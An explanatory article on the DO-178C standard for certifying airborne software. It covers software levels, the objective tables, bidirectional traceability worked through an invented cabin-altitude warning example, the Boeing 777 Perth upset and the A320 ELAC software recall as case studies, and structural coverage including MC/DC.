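# DO-178C: how airborne software is assured through software levels, traceability and structural coverage

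## What DO-178C is and how software gets its level

DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*, is the guidance that most developers follow to get the software in a civil aircraft approved. RTCA (formerly the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics), a standards body in Washington, published it in December 2011. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE (the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment), issued the same text as ED-12C in January 2012. The guidance applies to software in flight controls, engine controllers, cockpit displays and other installed equipment. It leaves the programming language and design method to the developer, but lists objectives, which are results the developer must show. The list grows with the harm that a fault in the software could cause, which engineers express as a software level from A (the strictest) to E.

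### Editions and authorship

RTCA has published four editions of DO-178. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study done for the US regulator, summarises their history. The first edition appeared in 1982 and revision A in 1985. Revision B, a complete rewrite begun in 1989, followed in December 1992. It introduced the present scale of levels and the tables that list the objectives for each one. A joint RTCA and EUROCAE committee worked on revision C from March 2005 to November 2011, under instructions to stay compatible with revision B wherever it could. Revision C updates revision B by correcting errors and filling gaps.

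Most of the new material in 2011 went into companion documents. DO-330 covers software tool qualification, and three supplements cover model-based development (DO-331), object-oriented programming (DO-332) and formal methods, meaning mathematical proof about software (DO-333). DO-248C contains 84 frequently asked questions and 21 discussion papers. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the committees that write these texts include every kind of interested party and that US law keeps their meetings open to the public.

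No revision of the core text was under way in 2026. EUROCAE's working-group page, *Aviation Software Standards*, lists drafts of new editions of the tool and question-and-answer documents for 2029 and of the model-based supplement for 2030, but nothing for ED-12C. A new supplement, DO-395, may matter more. It covers commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software, which developers seldom have the records to justify under the existing objectives. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) set out a first release for Levels C and D and a later one for A and B. According to RTCA's *Program Management Committee Meeting Summary* (2025), an FAA representative wanted to see how industry used the finished document before deciding about the two upper levels. In June 2026 the FAA (2026) still listed DO-395 as in work and planned a new advisory circular,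 AC 20-115E, to accompany it.

### Legal standing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recognises DO-178C, which is not itself a regulation, through advisory circular AC 20-115D, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). In the circular, the FAA calls it "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing that software complies with the airworthiness rules. A developer who uses DO-178C for this purpose must follow it in all applicable respects, including satisfying every objective for the assigned level.

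The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the same position in a parallel document, *AMC 20-115D* (2017). An alternative must meet the relevant requirements and ensure an equivalent level of software safety, and EASA must approve it separately for each product. Developers can therefore use another method, but they must convince EASA that the method is acceptable, which users of DO-178C don't have to do.

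Rushby explains that regulators certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. The FAA circular also covers propellers and equipment that the agency authorises under a technical standard order, its minimum performance standard for a type of device. If a supplier advertises an operating system as "DO-178C certified", this can mean at most that the evidence is ready to support someone's application for approval of an aircraft or equipment.

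Older editions remain in use. The FAA lets a company with an established DO-178B process keep it for new projects if the process has no known deficiencies and has already produced certified software at the same level or a higher one. The company may not claim that the new software satisfies DO-178C. For software approved under the first two editions, which used different scales, the FAA provides a conversion to the current levels. For example, software developed to Level 2 of DO-178A is acceptable for Levels B, C and D but not for A.

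### From failure condition to software level

The software level is set by the system safety assessment, not by the software team. Engineers carry out this assessment on the aircraft and its systems using two documents from the standards body SAE International: ARP4754B, on aircraft and system development, and ARP4761A, on safety assessment methods. Practice under ARP4754B is still settling, and SAE's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on areas that users may need help applying.

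The engineers begin with the functions of the aircraft, such as flight control, navigation or fuel management, and work out how each could fail. Rushby notes that malfunction and unintended function are often more serious than loss of the function. For example, if an autopilot disconnects with a warning, the pilots fly by hand, but if it pushes the nose down close to the ground, they may have no time to react. Each resulting effect on the aircraft and the people in it is a failure condition, which the engineers put into one of five classes. They then trace which systems could cause it, and which software inside those systems could cause it or contribute to it. The level of a piece of software is set by the worst failure condition it could cause or contribute to.

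| Level | Worst failure condition | Meaning | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Fly-by-wire software that could drive a control surface to its limit |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a crew too burdened to be relied on, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | Software that could show one pilot, but not the other, a false attitude without warning |
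| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin or significant extra work for the crew, possibly with injuries | Flight management software whose loss leaves the crew to navigate manually |
| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slight extra work for the crew | A text data link whose loss sends the crew back to voice radio |
| E | No safety effect | No effect on safe operation or crew workload | Passenger entertainment |

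The meanings given for catastrophic and hazardous follow EASA's guidance as Rushby and the training firm Sassofia (2024) restate it. The examples are only typical, because the level depends on the installation. The attitude display is listed at Level B, but if both pilots' displays run the same program, one coding error could show both pilots the same false horizon at once. Engineers would normally class that failure as catastrophic, which moves the program up to Level A even though its code is unchanged.

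Two programs that share a processor can have different levels only if partitioning keeps the less critical one from corrupting the other's memory or taking its processing time. Otherwise, both need the higher level. Confirming that the partitioning holds is therefore an objective at levels A through D.

The assigned level is a minimum, and a developer may work to a higher one, for instance to sell the same unit for several aircraft types. Once the regulator has agreed that Level E is right for the software, the developer has nothing further to show under DO-178C.

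### Where the figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from

Safety engineers also set a tolerable rate for each serious class of failure condition. For large aeroplanes, the governing rules are section 25.1309 of the US regulations and its European equivalent. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) amended the US rules to standardise how applicants assess systems, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the current guidance on compliance. The tolerable rates are much older than these documents. Rushby, citing the European guidance, gives them as 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic condition, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁵ for a major one.

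He reports a simple derivation of the strictest figure. Suppose a type of aircraft has a fleet of 100, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years:

100 × 3,000 × 33 ≈ 10⁷ flight hours

Suppose also that each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failure conditions apiece, or 100 conditions in all. If none of them is to be expected in the whole life of the fleet, each can have a budget of about

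1 ÷ (10⁷ × 100) = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The arithmetic is loose. At exactly that rate, a given condition has about a 1 in 100 chance of ever occurring in the fleet, but the hundred conditions together would still produce about one event. Historical accident rates lead to the same figure. Earlier aircraft, with little software, had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Dividing the resulting 10⁻⁷ per hour among 100 conditions gives 10⁻⁹.

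Rushby adds that production runs now reach the thousands and that aircraft fly more hours over longer lives. A fleet of 5,000, even at the old rate of use, would log fifty times the hours assumed in the derivation. EASA keeps the figure as a commonly accepted aid to engineering judgement. A low probability is also not enough by itself, because the rules forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

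These rates apply to failure conditions. DO-178C sets no failure rate for software, so a safety engineer may not assume a rate of 10⁻⁹ for a program in a calculation just because it is Level A. Hydraulic pumps wear out, and years of service data show how often they fail, but a program fails whenever inputs trigger an error already in it. The level determines how much work goes into finding such errors before flight. Whether more work leads to proportionately fewer errors is a separate, empirical question.

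### The Annex A tables

Tables A-1 to A-10 at the back of DO-178C list the objectives. The table below gives the number of objectives for each level and, in brackets, how many must be satisfied with independence.

| Table | Subject | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | Planning | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| A-2 | Development | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| A-3 | Checking the high-level requirements | 7 (3) | 7 (3) | 6 | 3 |
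| A-4 | Checking the design | 13 (6) | 13 (3) | 9 | 1 |
| A-5 | Checking the code and its integration | 9 (5) | 9 (3) | 8 | 1 |
| A-6 | Testing the executable program | 5 (2) | 5 (1) | 5 | 3 |
| A-7 | Checking the verification itself | 9 (9) | 7 (3) | 6 | 1 |
| A-8 | Configuration management | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A-9 | Quality assurance | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
| A-10 | Liaison with the regulator | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
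| Total | | 71 (30) | 69 (18) | 62 (5) | 26 (2) |

Each row of an Annex A table states one objective and cites the paragraph that explains it. In the first row of Table A-3, for example, the objective is to show that the high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, and the paragraph is 6.3.1.a. The row then gives references to suggested activities and has a column for each software level. A filled circle means that the developer must meet the objective with independence, an open circle means that the developer must meet it, and a blank means that it is optional. This row has filled circles at levels A and B and open circles at C and D. The last columns show which record will hold the evidence, here the Software Verification Results, and how strictly the developer must control changes to it.

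Applicants must meet DO-178C's objectives, but its activities are closer to advice, because applicants can adopt different ones if the regulator agrees. For that reason, Holloway and Graydon's reconstruction of the document's reasoning included little of the activities, which surprised them.

Older literature gives different totals. Rushby lists 66, 65, 57 and 28 objectives for Levels A to D, which is correct for DO-178B. DO-178C, published in 2011, added objectives at the top three levels, including two for parameter data, the configuration files that change how a program behaves without changing its code. The Level D total fell because developers no longer have to show low-level requirements or source code at that level.

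Independence guards against mistakes that people would repeat when checking their own work. Suppose a requirement has a warning sound below 500 feet above the ground, and a programmer takes this to mean 500 feet above sea level. If the same programmer writes the test, the test will contain the same misreading and the program will pass. A second person, working from the requirement, has a fair chance of reading it correctly and seeing the test fail. DO-178C requires only that the checker be someone other than the person who produced the item, so the two may sit at adjacent desks. In quality assurance, independence also means having the authority to get problems corrected.

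### What each level adds

Holloway and Graydon set out to write down the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit, starting from Level D. Their top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. At Level D, this claim requires that the high-level requirements satisfactorily refine the system requirements given to the software team, and that the executable program satisfy those high-level requirements. Both conditions concern correctness. Getting from correctness to safety requires assuming that the system requirements were valid, which safety engineers working outside DO-178C confirm. The software team sends these engineers any derived requirement, one that arose during development and has no parent among the system requirements, so that they can look for new hazards.

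Alongside this main argument, Holloway and Graydon give a confidence argument, which explains why anybody should believe the evidence. It covers planning, checks on the verification work, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the regulator.

A Level D program is thus judged mainly by its requirements and its behaviour under test. Level C adds 36 objectives, the largest increase between levels. The developer must write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and check the design and source code against them. The tests must also cover the low-level requirements and execute every statement in the code.

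Level B adds only seven objectives to those of Level C. Three concern whether the requirements and design suit the computer that will run the program, three concern whether the design and code can be verified, and one is a stricter measure of test coverage. The bigger change is in who does the checking. Levels C and D require independence only for quality assurance, while Level B also requires it for 13 other objectives, including the reviews of requirements and part of the testing.

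Level A adds two objectives to those of Level B, both in Table A-7. One requires MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure, and the other requires a check of any compiler-generated machine code that can't be traced to a line of source. Level A also requires independence for twelve more objectives. In Holloway and Graydon's scheme, all these additions belong to the confidence argument. The main argument is the same at both levels, so a developer moving from B to A must give stronger grounds for believing the evidence but doesn't have to establish anything new about the program's correctness.

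## How requirements, traces, tests and version control fit together

Most of the objectives in the Annex A tables concern a chain of records that starts with a requirement on the aircraft system and ends with a test result. The example below follows one requirement through the chain to show how the records connect. The example is invented, including its numbers and labels.

### One requirement from start to finish

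Engineers express the air pressure in an airliner's cabin as a cabin altitude, the height at which the outside air would have the same pressure. If the cabin altitude gets too high, the people on board don't get enough oxygen. Suppose the systems engineers give the software team requirement SYS-12: the system shall warn the crew within 1 second when the cabin altitude rises above 10,000 feet.

The pressure sensor sends a reading every 0.1 second, and a single reading is sometimes wrong. The software team therefore writes a high-level requirement, HLR-40: the software shall turn on the warning when five consecutive readings are above 10,000 feet. A reviewer checks whether this is fast enough. The first high reading arrives at most 0.1 second after the cabin crosses the limit, and the fifth arrives 0.4 second later. That leaves about half a second for the rest of the system to sound the horn.

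A designer then writes a low-level requirement, LLR-112. The software shall keep a count, add 1 for each reading above 10,000 feet up to a maximum of 5, and reset the count to 0 after any other reading. The warning shall be on when the count is 5 and off otherwise. A programmer can write the code from this without asking any questions:

```
if (altitude_ft > 10000) {
    if (count < 5) { count = count + 1; }
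} else {
    count = 0;
}
warning_on = (count == 5);
```

The whole chain looks like this:

| Item | What the team writes | What a reviewer checks | Trace link |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement | SYS-12 | Whether 10,000 feet and 1 second are the right figures (systems engineers do this outside DO-178C) | Systems engineers keep their own links to the aircraft's functions |
| High-level requirement | HLR-40 | Whether it complies with SYS-12 and a test could verify it | SYS-12 to HLR-40 |
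| Low-level requirement | LLR-112 | Whether it complies with HLR-40 and fits the design | HLR-40 to LLR-112 |
| Source code | The lines above | Whether they do what LLR-112 requires and follow the coding standard | LLR-112 to the source code |
| Executable code | The compiled and linked program | Whether the build is complete, with no missing modules or memory overlaps | None; a build record lists the source versions and the compiler |
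| Test case | TC-7: supply five readings of 10,001 feet and expect the warning at the fifth | Whether TC-7 and its companions cover HLR-40 fully | HLR-40 to TC-7 |
| Test procedure | TP-3: the script that feeds in the readings and records the output | Whether it carries out TC-7 correctly | TC-7 to TP-3 |
| Test result | Pass or fail, with the version tested | Whether the output matches, and why if it doesn't | TP-3 to the result |

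At Level D the developer can leave LLR-112 and the source code out of this chain.

### What each direction of tracing catches

Traceability is bidirectional if an engineer can follow these links both ways. Following them forward exposes missing work. Suppose another system requirement, SYS-13, lets the crew silence the horn. If an engineer looks for a high-level requirement linked to SYS-13 and finds none, the software team forgot the feature. Following the links forward also exposes requirements that have code but no test.

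Following the links backward exposes work that nobody requested. Suppose the programmer copied a file from an older product, and it contains a function that switches the warning off while mechanics test the sensor. The function traces to no low-level requirement. If something triggered it in flight, the crew would lose the warning without knowing it. The team must delete the function or write a requirement that justifies it, and that requirement then needs its own review and tests.

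A trace link only records that somebody believed two items corresponded. If the designer had written "10,000 feet or above" in LLR-112, the link to HLR-40 would still exist and a tracing tool would show no gap. To find the mistake, a reviewer would have to compare the two texts, or someone would have to run a test at exactly 10,000 feet. If 10,000 feet were itself an unsafe limit, the warning would come too late even if every link were in place and every test passed.

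### Why a derived requirement goes back to the safety engineers

While working on the design, the team realises that the sensor's messages sometimes fail to arrive. It adds HLR-43, which requires the software to use the previous reading if one is missing. No system requirement covers missing readings, so HLR-43 is a derived requirement. The team labels it as derived and records the reason for it. Otherwise, someone tracing backward could not tell it apart from a feature added by accident.

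Like every derived requirement, HLR-43 then goes to the safety engineers. A safety engineer would ask what happens if the sensor's cable breaks and the cabin then loses pressure. The software would keep using the last reading, perhaps 7,000 feet, and would never turn on the warning. A programmer could overlook this danger because losing one of the ten readings in a second makes little difference.

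The safety engineer might accept HLR-43 on condition that the software reuses a reading for no more than 0.3 seconds and then reports a sensor fault to the crew. The original assessment, which set the software level, could not have covered this danger because the software team introduced the behaviour that creates it afterwards.

### Tests written from requirements

Developers can't test every combination of inputs. Five 16-bit readings can take 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations of values, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 38 billion years. The statistical methods used to judge the quality of physical devices don't work for software, according to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which was written for DO-178B. Testers therefore have to select test cases, and under DO-178C they must derive these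 from the requirements.

Normal-range cases use inputs that the software should expect in service, including values on either side of a limit. Robustness cases use abnormal inputs and conditions. For the cabin warning, a tester might write these:

| Kind | What the tester supplies | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal range | Five readings of 10,001 feet | Warning on at the fifth |
| Normal range | Five readings of exactly 10,000 feet | No warning |
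| Normal range | Four readings of 10,001 feet, then one of 9,999 | No warning |
| Robustness | No readings for 1 second | Sensor fault after 0.3 second |
| Robustness | A restart while the cabin is at 12,000 feet | Warning on at the fifth reading after the restart |

A tester might also want to test a reading of 200,000 feet, which no working sensor would send. None of the requirements so far covers this, so the tester has no expected result and must ask the team for a new requirement. Writing robustness cases often improves the requirements in this way before anybody runs a test.

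Testers must take expected results from the requirements, not from the code. Suppose the programmer typed `>=` where the example has `>`, so that a reading of exactly 10,000 feet counts as high. A tester who worked from this code would expect "warning on" at that reading, and the faulty program would pass, whereas a tester who worked from HLR-40 would expect "no warning", and the program would fail.

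DO-178C describes three kinds of test, which tend to find different errors. Low-level tests run a small piece of code against its low-level requirements and are good at finding faulty logic such as the `>=`. Software integration tests run several pieces together and could reveal, for example, that the module reading the sensor outputs metres while the counter works in feet. Hardware/software integration tests run the program on the target computer, the type that will fly, and might reveal that a higher-priority task sometimes delays the counter by half a second. A developer doesn't have to test every requirement in all three ways. If an integration test already covers a low-level requirement adequately, it doesn't need a separate low-level test.

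### The Boeing 777 upset near Perth

An incident on 1 August 2005 shows what this kind of testing can miss. A Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur was climbing through 38,000 feet when its displays indicated that it was near its overspeed and stall limits at the same time. The nose pitched up, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and the crew returned to Perth.

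The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the air data inertial reference unit, which measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers and sends the values to the flight controls. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) reconstructs the sequence:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers give an output of zero, but this one gave a high value. The unit stopped using it and stored a record of the fault.
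2. The unit lost power and restarted, as it did whenever somebody shut down the aircraft's electrical system. The software did not check the stored record at start-up, so it no longer recognised accelerometer 5 as faulty.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it, but let accelerometer 5 back into the calculations for the flight controls.

The error was in every version of the software. In version -03, other functions happened to suppress its effect. In December 1998 the manufacturer released version -04, which changed those functions to make the units easier to repair, and this exposed the error again.

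The developers had followed DO-178A and changes then being prepared for DO-178B. They checked all the features of the navigation software, but no test combined a high-value failure, a restart and a second large failure in that order. The ATSB reported that the conditions "were not identified in the testing requirements, so were not tested".

A tester could easily have missed them even with robustness cases. Restarting the unit with one failed accelerometer would not have revealed the error, which took effect only when another accelerometer failed. A tester who simulated two failures would probably have used the usual zero output. Four other units of the same type had each had two accelerometers fail without reporting false values.

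Boeing had protected the flight controls with a function in the primary flight computer that moderated false values from the unit, and kept it even after analysis and testing indicated that such values could not occur. The ATSB credits this function, along with a comparison against a backup unit, with preventing a more severe upset. However, the unit's redundancy also let the aircraft fly for four years with a failed accelerometer. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a NASA paper about the incident, is named after this danger.

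On 29 August 2005, the FAA ordered airlines to go back to version -03, which still contained the error but suppressed its effect. The manufacturer then produced version -08, which removed the error. It tested -08 by, among other things, making several internal parts fail and then turning the power off and on.

### Configuration management

A developer can go back to an earlier version only if they still have it and know exactly what it contains. This is the job of configuration management, the subject of Table A-8. A passed test is also of little use unless the records show which version of the program was tested. Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C relies critically on the integrity of its records.

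The developer must first give every requirements document, source file, test script and executable a name and a version. It then establishes baselines, which are approved sets of versions that belong together, such as version 5 of the requirements, version 3 of the counter code and the executable built from them. Nobody may alter a baseline afterwards, so any change produces new versions and eventually a new baseline.

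Suppose a tester finds the `>=` error after the team has set a baseline. The tester files a problem report describing what happened and in which version. Under change control, the team decides whether to fix the error, authorises any change and records what it did. The trace links lead from the changed line to LLR-112 and HLR-40, and from there to the tests that need rerunning.

Three further objectives protect the finished program. The developer must keep an archive from which it can retrieve and rebuild a released version years later. It must control loading, so that the right program goes into the right computer without corruption. It must also control the build environment, including the compiler and its settings, because a newer compiler can turn the same source code into different machine code that the earlier tests did not cover.

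DO-178C controls some records more strictly than others. Control category 1 includes baselines, problem reports and formal change review. Control category 2 is lighter and requires the developer to identify the item, protect it from unauthorised changes and be able to retrieve it. High-level requirements and executable code are in category 1 at all four levels. Low-level requirements and test procedures are in category 1 at Levels A and B and in category 2 at Level C. Test procedures are also in category 2 at Level D. Test results are always in category 2. They record a particular test run, so a new run calls for a new record rather than a revision of the old one.

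### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without a command at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) text reproduced in NTSB Reports' *October 30, 2025 · Airbus A320-232 · N605JB* (2025). The airline's fault report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, attributed the event to one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll.

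On 28 November, Airbus sent airlines an alert, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), instructing them to remove software version L104 from the ELAC B model of the computer and return to version L103+ before the next flight. EASA and the FAA made the change mandatory the same day.

The alert describes how to go back to a known version. Mechanics read the part numbers of both computers to check for L104. If the computers could accept new software on board, the mechanics loaded L103+ into one, read its part number again to confirm the version, and then did the same with the other. If not, they replaced both computers with units that already had L103+. Airbus allowed three hours of labour for the job. It told airlines to disregard the parts catalogue's restrictions on swapping these units until it amended the catalogue. Airlines also had to report the completed work within a week.

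Around 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed changes, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register but estimated that only about 550 might need the work. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) cited unnamed sources who said about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware, which takes longer than loading software. Even so, fewer than 100 aircraft were still grounded on 1 December, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC.

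The paperwork took until July 2026, when EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order. The directive listed the affected and acceptable computers by part number, required changes to flight manuals and allowed airlines to install later versions that Airbus declares eligible.

The trade publication AeroMorning reports that Airbus had developed L104 to improve protection against loss of control in flight, so the recalled aircraft lost that improvement when they returned to L103+.

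### Why L104 was vulnerable

Airbus's alert attributed the problem to a vulnerability to solar flares in ELAC B hardware running L104. Earlier ELAC B versions did not have this vulnerability. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. The suspected mechanism is a single event upset, in which a high-energy particle strikes a chip and flips a bit. SIDC reports that Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all but this one.

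Investigators have not established that this happened on the JetBlue flight. The NTSB text describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor and the investigation as ongoing. In July 2026, EASA still called the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor". None of these documents explains which change in L104 created the vulnerability.

The source of the particle is also uncertain. Airbus publicly cited intense solar radiation, but SIDC notes that the Sun was not producing a burst of high-energy protons on 30 October and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible.

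*Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, reports preliminary US information that the pitch-down "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover". Three passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which makes the computers, cite the notice to dispute the radiation explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. But the two accounts are compatible, since a flipped bit could cause a switch from one computer to the other. The NTSB had used almost the same wording on 7 November, three weeks before Airbus announced its findings.

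*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) gives the most specific explanation. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other computer channels did not cross-check, and that the software had too little protection of its own. He presents this as a guess, because Airbus had released nothing further by May 2026.

The protections he means are well known. When Daniels worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380, the developers stored three copies of every critical value so the program could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from the others. DO-248C, the companion document of questions and discussion papers, describes this technique and many others, including checksums and watchdog timers, but requires none of them. In a DO-178C project, such a protection would start as a requirement, often a derived one, and a tester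 would then deliberately corrupt one copy to see whether the software repaired it. Airbus's published information doesn't show whether L104 lacked such a requirement or had one that the code failed to meet.

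## How structural coverage and MC/DC check the tests

A program can pass every test written from its requirements even though some of its code has never run. The testers may have missed a case, or a programmer may have added code that no requirement mentions. At Levels A to C, developers must therefore measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure the requirements-based tests exercised.

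### From a coverage gap to its cause

Testers first confirm that every requirement has adequate normal-range and robustness tests, then run those tests while a coverage tool records which parts of the code execute, often through small probes inserted into the source. The tool lists whatever the tests did not exercise, and the team must explain each gap. Hayhurst and Veerhusen list four possible causes in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*. The examples here extend the invented cabin altitude warning.

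| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing test | No test cuts off the sensor, so the code that reports a sensor fault never runs | Write the test from the existing requirement |
| Missing requirement | A programmer made the software ignore readings above 60,000 feet and told nobody | Write the requirement, send it to the safety engineers if it is derived, then test it |
| Dead code: left in by mistake and unable to run in any configuration | A filter from an older product that nothing calls | Delete it and decide which tests to rerun |
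| Deactivated code: left in on purpose but not for use in this installation | Support for a second horn that only some aircraft have | Test it in the configuration that uses it, or, if no aircraft should run it, show that nothing can activate it by accident |

DO-178C gives no credit for closing a gap the quickest way, which is to read the untested lines and write a test that makes them run. Testers may not take expected results from the code for the same reason. In the second example, a test written this way would pass and raise coverage, but nobody would have asked whether ignoring the reading is safe. Hayhurst and colleagues add that tests written from code can't reveal a requirement the programmer forgot to implement, because there is no code to write them from.

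*An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage* (Chilenski, 2001) treats coverage mainly as a check on the development process. The problem Chilenski had most often noticed behind coverage gaps was an undocumented design or coding decision. A test written from the code would leave that decision undocumented.

### Statement coverage, decision coverage and MC/DC

Suppose a warning horn should sound if the cabin altitude is too high and the aircraft is in flight, or if someone presses a test button. The in-flight condition keeps the horn from sounding on the ground at very high-altitude airports.

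```
if ((A && B) || C) { sound_horn(); }
```

Here A means that the cabin altitude is above 10,000 feet, B that the aircraft is in flight and C that somebody is pressing the button. Each is a condition, a true-or-false expression with no logical operator. The whole expression in the outer brackets is a decision. A test written as TFF makes A true and B and C false.

| Measure | Levels | What the tests must do | Enough for this example |
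|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | A, B, C | Execute every statement | TTF |
| Decision coverage | A, B | Make every decision come out both true and false | TTF, FFF |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | A | Also show that each condition independently affects its decision's outcome | TTF, FTF, TFF, TFT |

A decision doesn't have to control a branch. The line `warning_on = (count == 5)` in the earlier example contains one too.

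To show a condition's independent effect, a tester needs two tests between which the condition changes and so does the outcome, while the other conditions stay the same. The four tests in the last row give a pair for each condition:

| Condition | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| A | TTF: horn sounds | FTF: silent |
| B | TTF: horn sounds | TFF: silent |
| C | TFF: silent | TFT: horn sounds |

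Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and" between A and B. TTF still sounds the horn and FFF still leaves it silent, so a team that ran only these two tests would have full decision coverage and see no failures. TFF exposes the error, because the horn sounds on the ground when it should be silent.

Hayhurst and Veerhusen found that MC/DC is good at catching a single wrong operator or variable but less dependable at catching misplaced brackets. For example, the same four tests pass if the programmer wrote A and (B or C), which disables the test button whenever the cabin altitude is normal. FFT, the test in which a mechanic presses the button in a hangar, exposes this error. MC/DC doesn't require that test, but a tester working from the requirements would probably write it first.

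MC/DC also does little to check numerical limits. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of an output that should turn on above 2,500 feet. Tests at 25 and 32,000 feet satisfy MC/DC, but they would still pass if the programmer had typed almost any other limit between those altitudes. Requirements-based tests close to the limit, like those for the cabin warning, can catch such errors.

### How many tests MC/DC needs

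Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, presented MC/DC as a way to get much of the benefit of testing every combination of conditions at far lower cost. For a decision with *n* independent conditions, MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests, while all combinations need 2ⁿ. With three conditions that is 4 tests against 8. With 36, it is 37 tests against about 69 billion. At 100 tests a second, the 37 tests take less than half a second, while all combinations take

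2³⁶ ÷ 100 ≈ 6.9 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 22 years.

Expressions of this size exist, but they are rare. Chilenski counted the conditions in every logical expression in five Level A units from two aircraft models in 1995:

| Conditions in the expression | Number of expressions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16,491 |
| 2 | 2,262 |
| 3 | 685 |
| 4 | 391 |
| 5 | 131 |
| 6–10 | 219 |
| 11–15 | 35 |
| 16–20 | 36 |
| 21–35 | 4 |
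| 36–76 | 2 |

About 81% of the expressions have a single condition. For these, MC/DC and decision coverage require the same tests, so the extra work at Level A comes from the remaining fifth.

### Unique-cause and masking MC/DC

The pairs above follow the unique-cause form of MC/DC, in which only one condition may change between the two tests. This form fails when one condition can't change without another. For example, A appears twice in (A and B) or (A and C). DO-178C counts each appearance as a separate condition, but a test can't change one without changing the other.

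Masking MC/DC lets other conditions change as long as they can't affect the outcome. In the horn example, TFF and FFT form a valid masking pair for C. A also changes, but "A and B" is false in both tests, so the difference in outcome must come from C. A tester can therefore replace TFT with the hangar test, FFT, and still achieve MC/DC with four tests. This set also detects the misplaced bracket. Under the unique-cause rule, using FFT to show C's effect would require a fifth test, FFF.

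Chilenski compared masking MC/DC, unique-cause MC/DC and a hybrid of the two on expressions from the five units and on artificial expressions with deliberate errors. The three forms were almost equally likely to detect an error, and he recommended masking, which is easier to achieve than unique-cause. DO-178B's definition described only the unique-cause form. According to Patmos Engineering's *DO-178B and DO-178C Differences*, DO-178C also allows masking and a short-circuit form, which suits languages that skip the rest of an expression once its outcome is certain.

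### Coupling and code added by the compiler

Two modules can each have full MC/DC and still fail together. For example, the counter might read the cabin altitude just before the sensor module updates it, and so always use an old value. At Levels A to C, developers must also check data coupling and control coupling. Data coupling is a module's dependence on data that it does not fully control, such as the counter's dependence on the altitude. Control coupling is one module's influence over whether or when another runs. Developers list these connections and confirm that the requirements-based tests exercised them.

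Machine code can also differ from the source code because a compiler may add instructions that correspond to no line of source, such as a check that an array index is within range. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which execute every source statement may execute 75% or less of the machine code. The extra check at Level A is meant to verify the added code. The team does not have to repeat MC/DC on the machine code, although the tutorial notes that people commonly believe it must. DO-178B mentioned the Level A check in its text but not in its objective tables, and Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B*, lists it among the older edition's "hidden objectives". DO-178C made it a separate objective, as AdaCore's *What is DO-178C?* notes.

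### When a coverage tool needs qualification

If a faulty coverage tool reports 100% when the true figure is 95%, the team will not look for the gaps. A developer must qualify a tool (show that it can be trusted for its job) if it replaces, reduces or automates a DO-178C process and nobody verifies its output. A team that checked every coverage result by hand would not need to qualify the tool.

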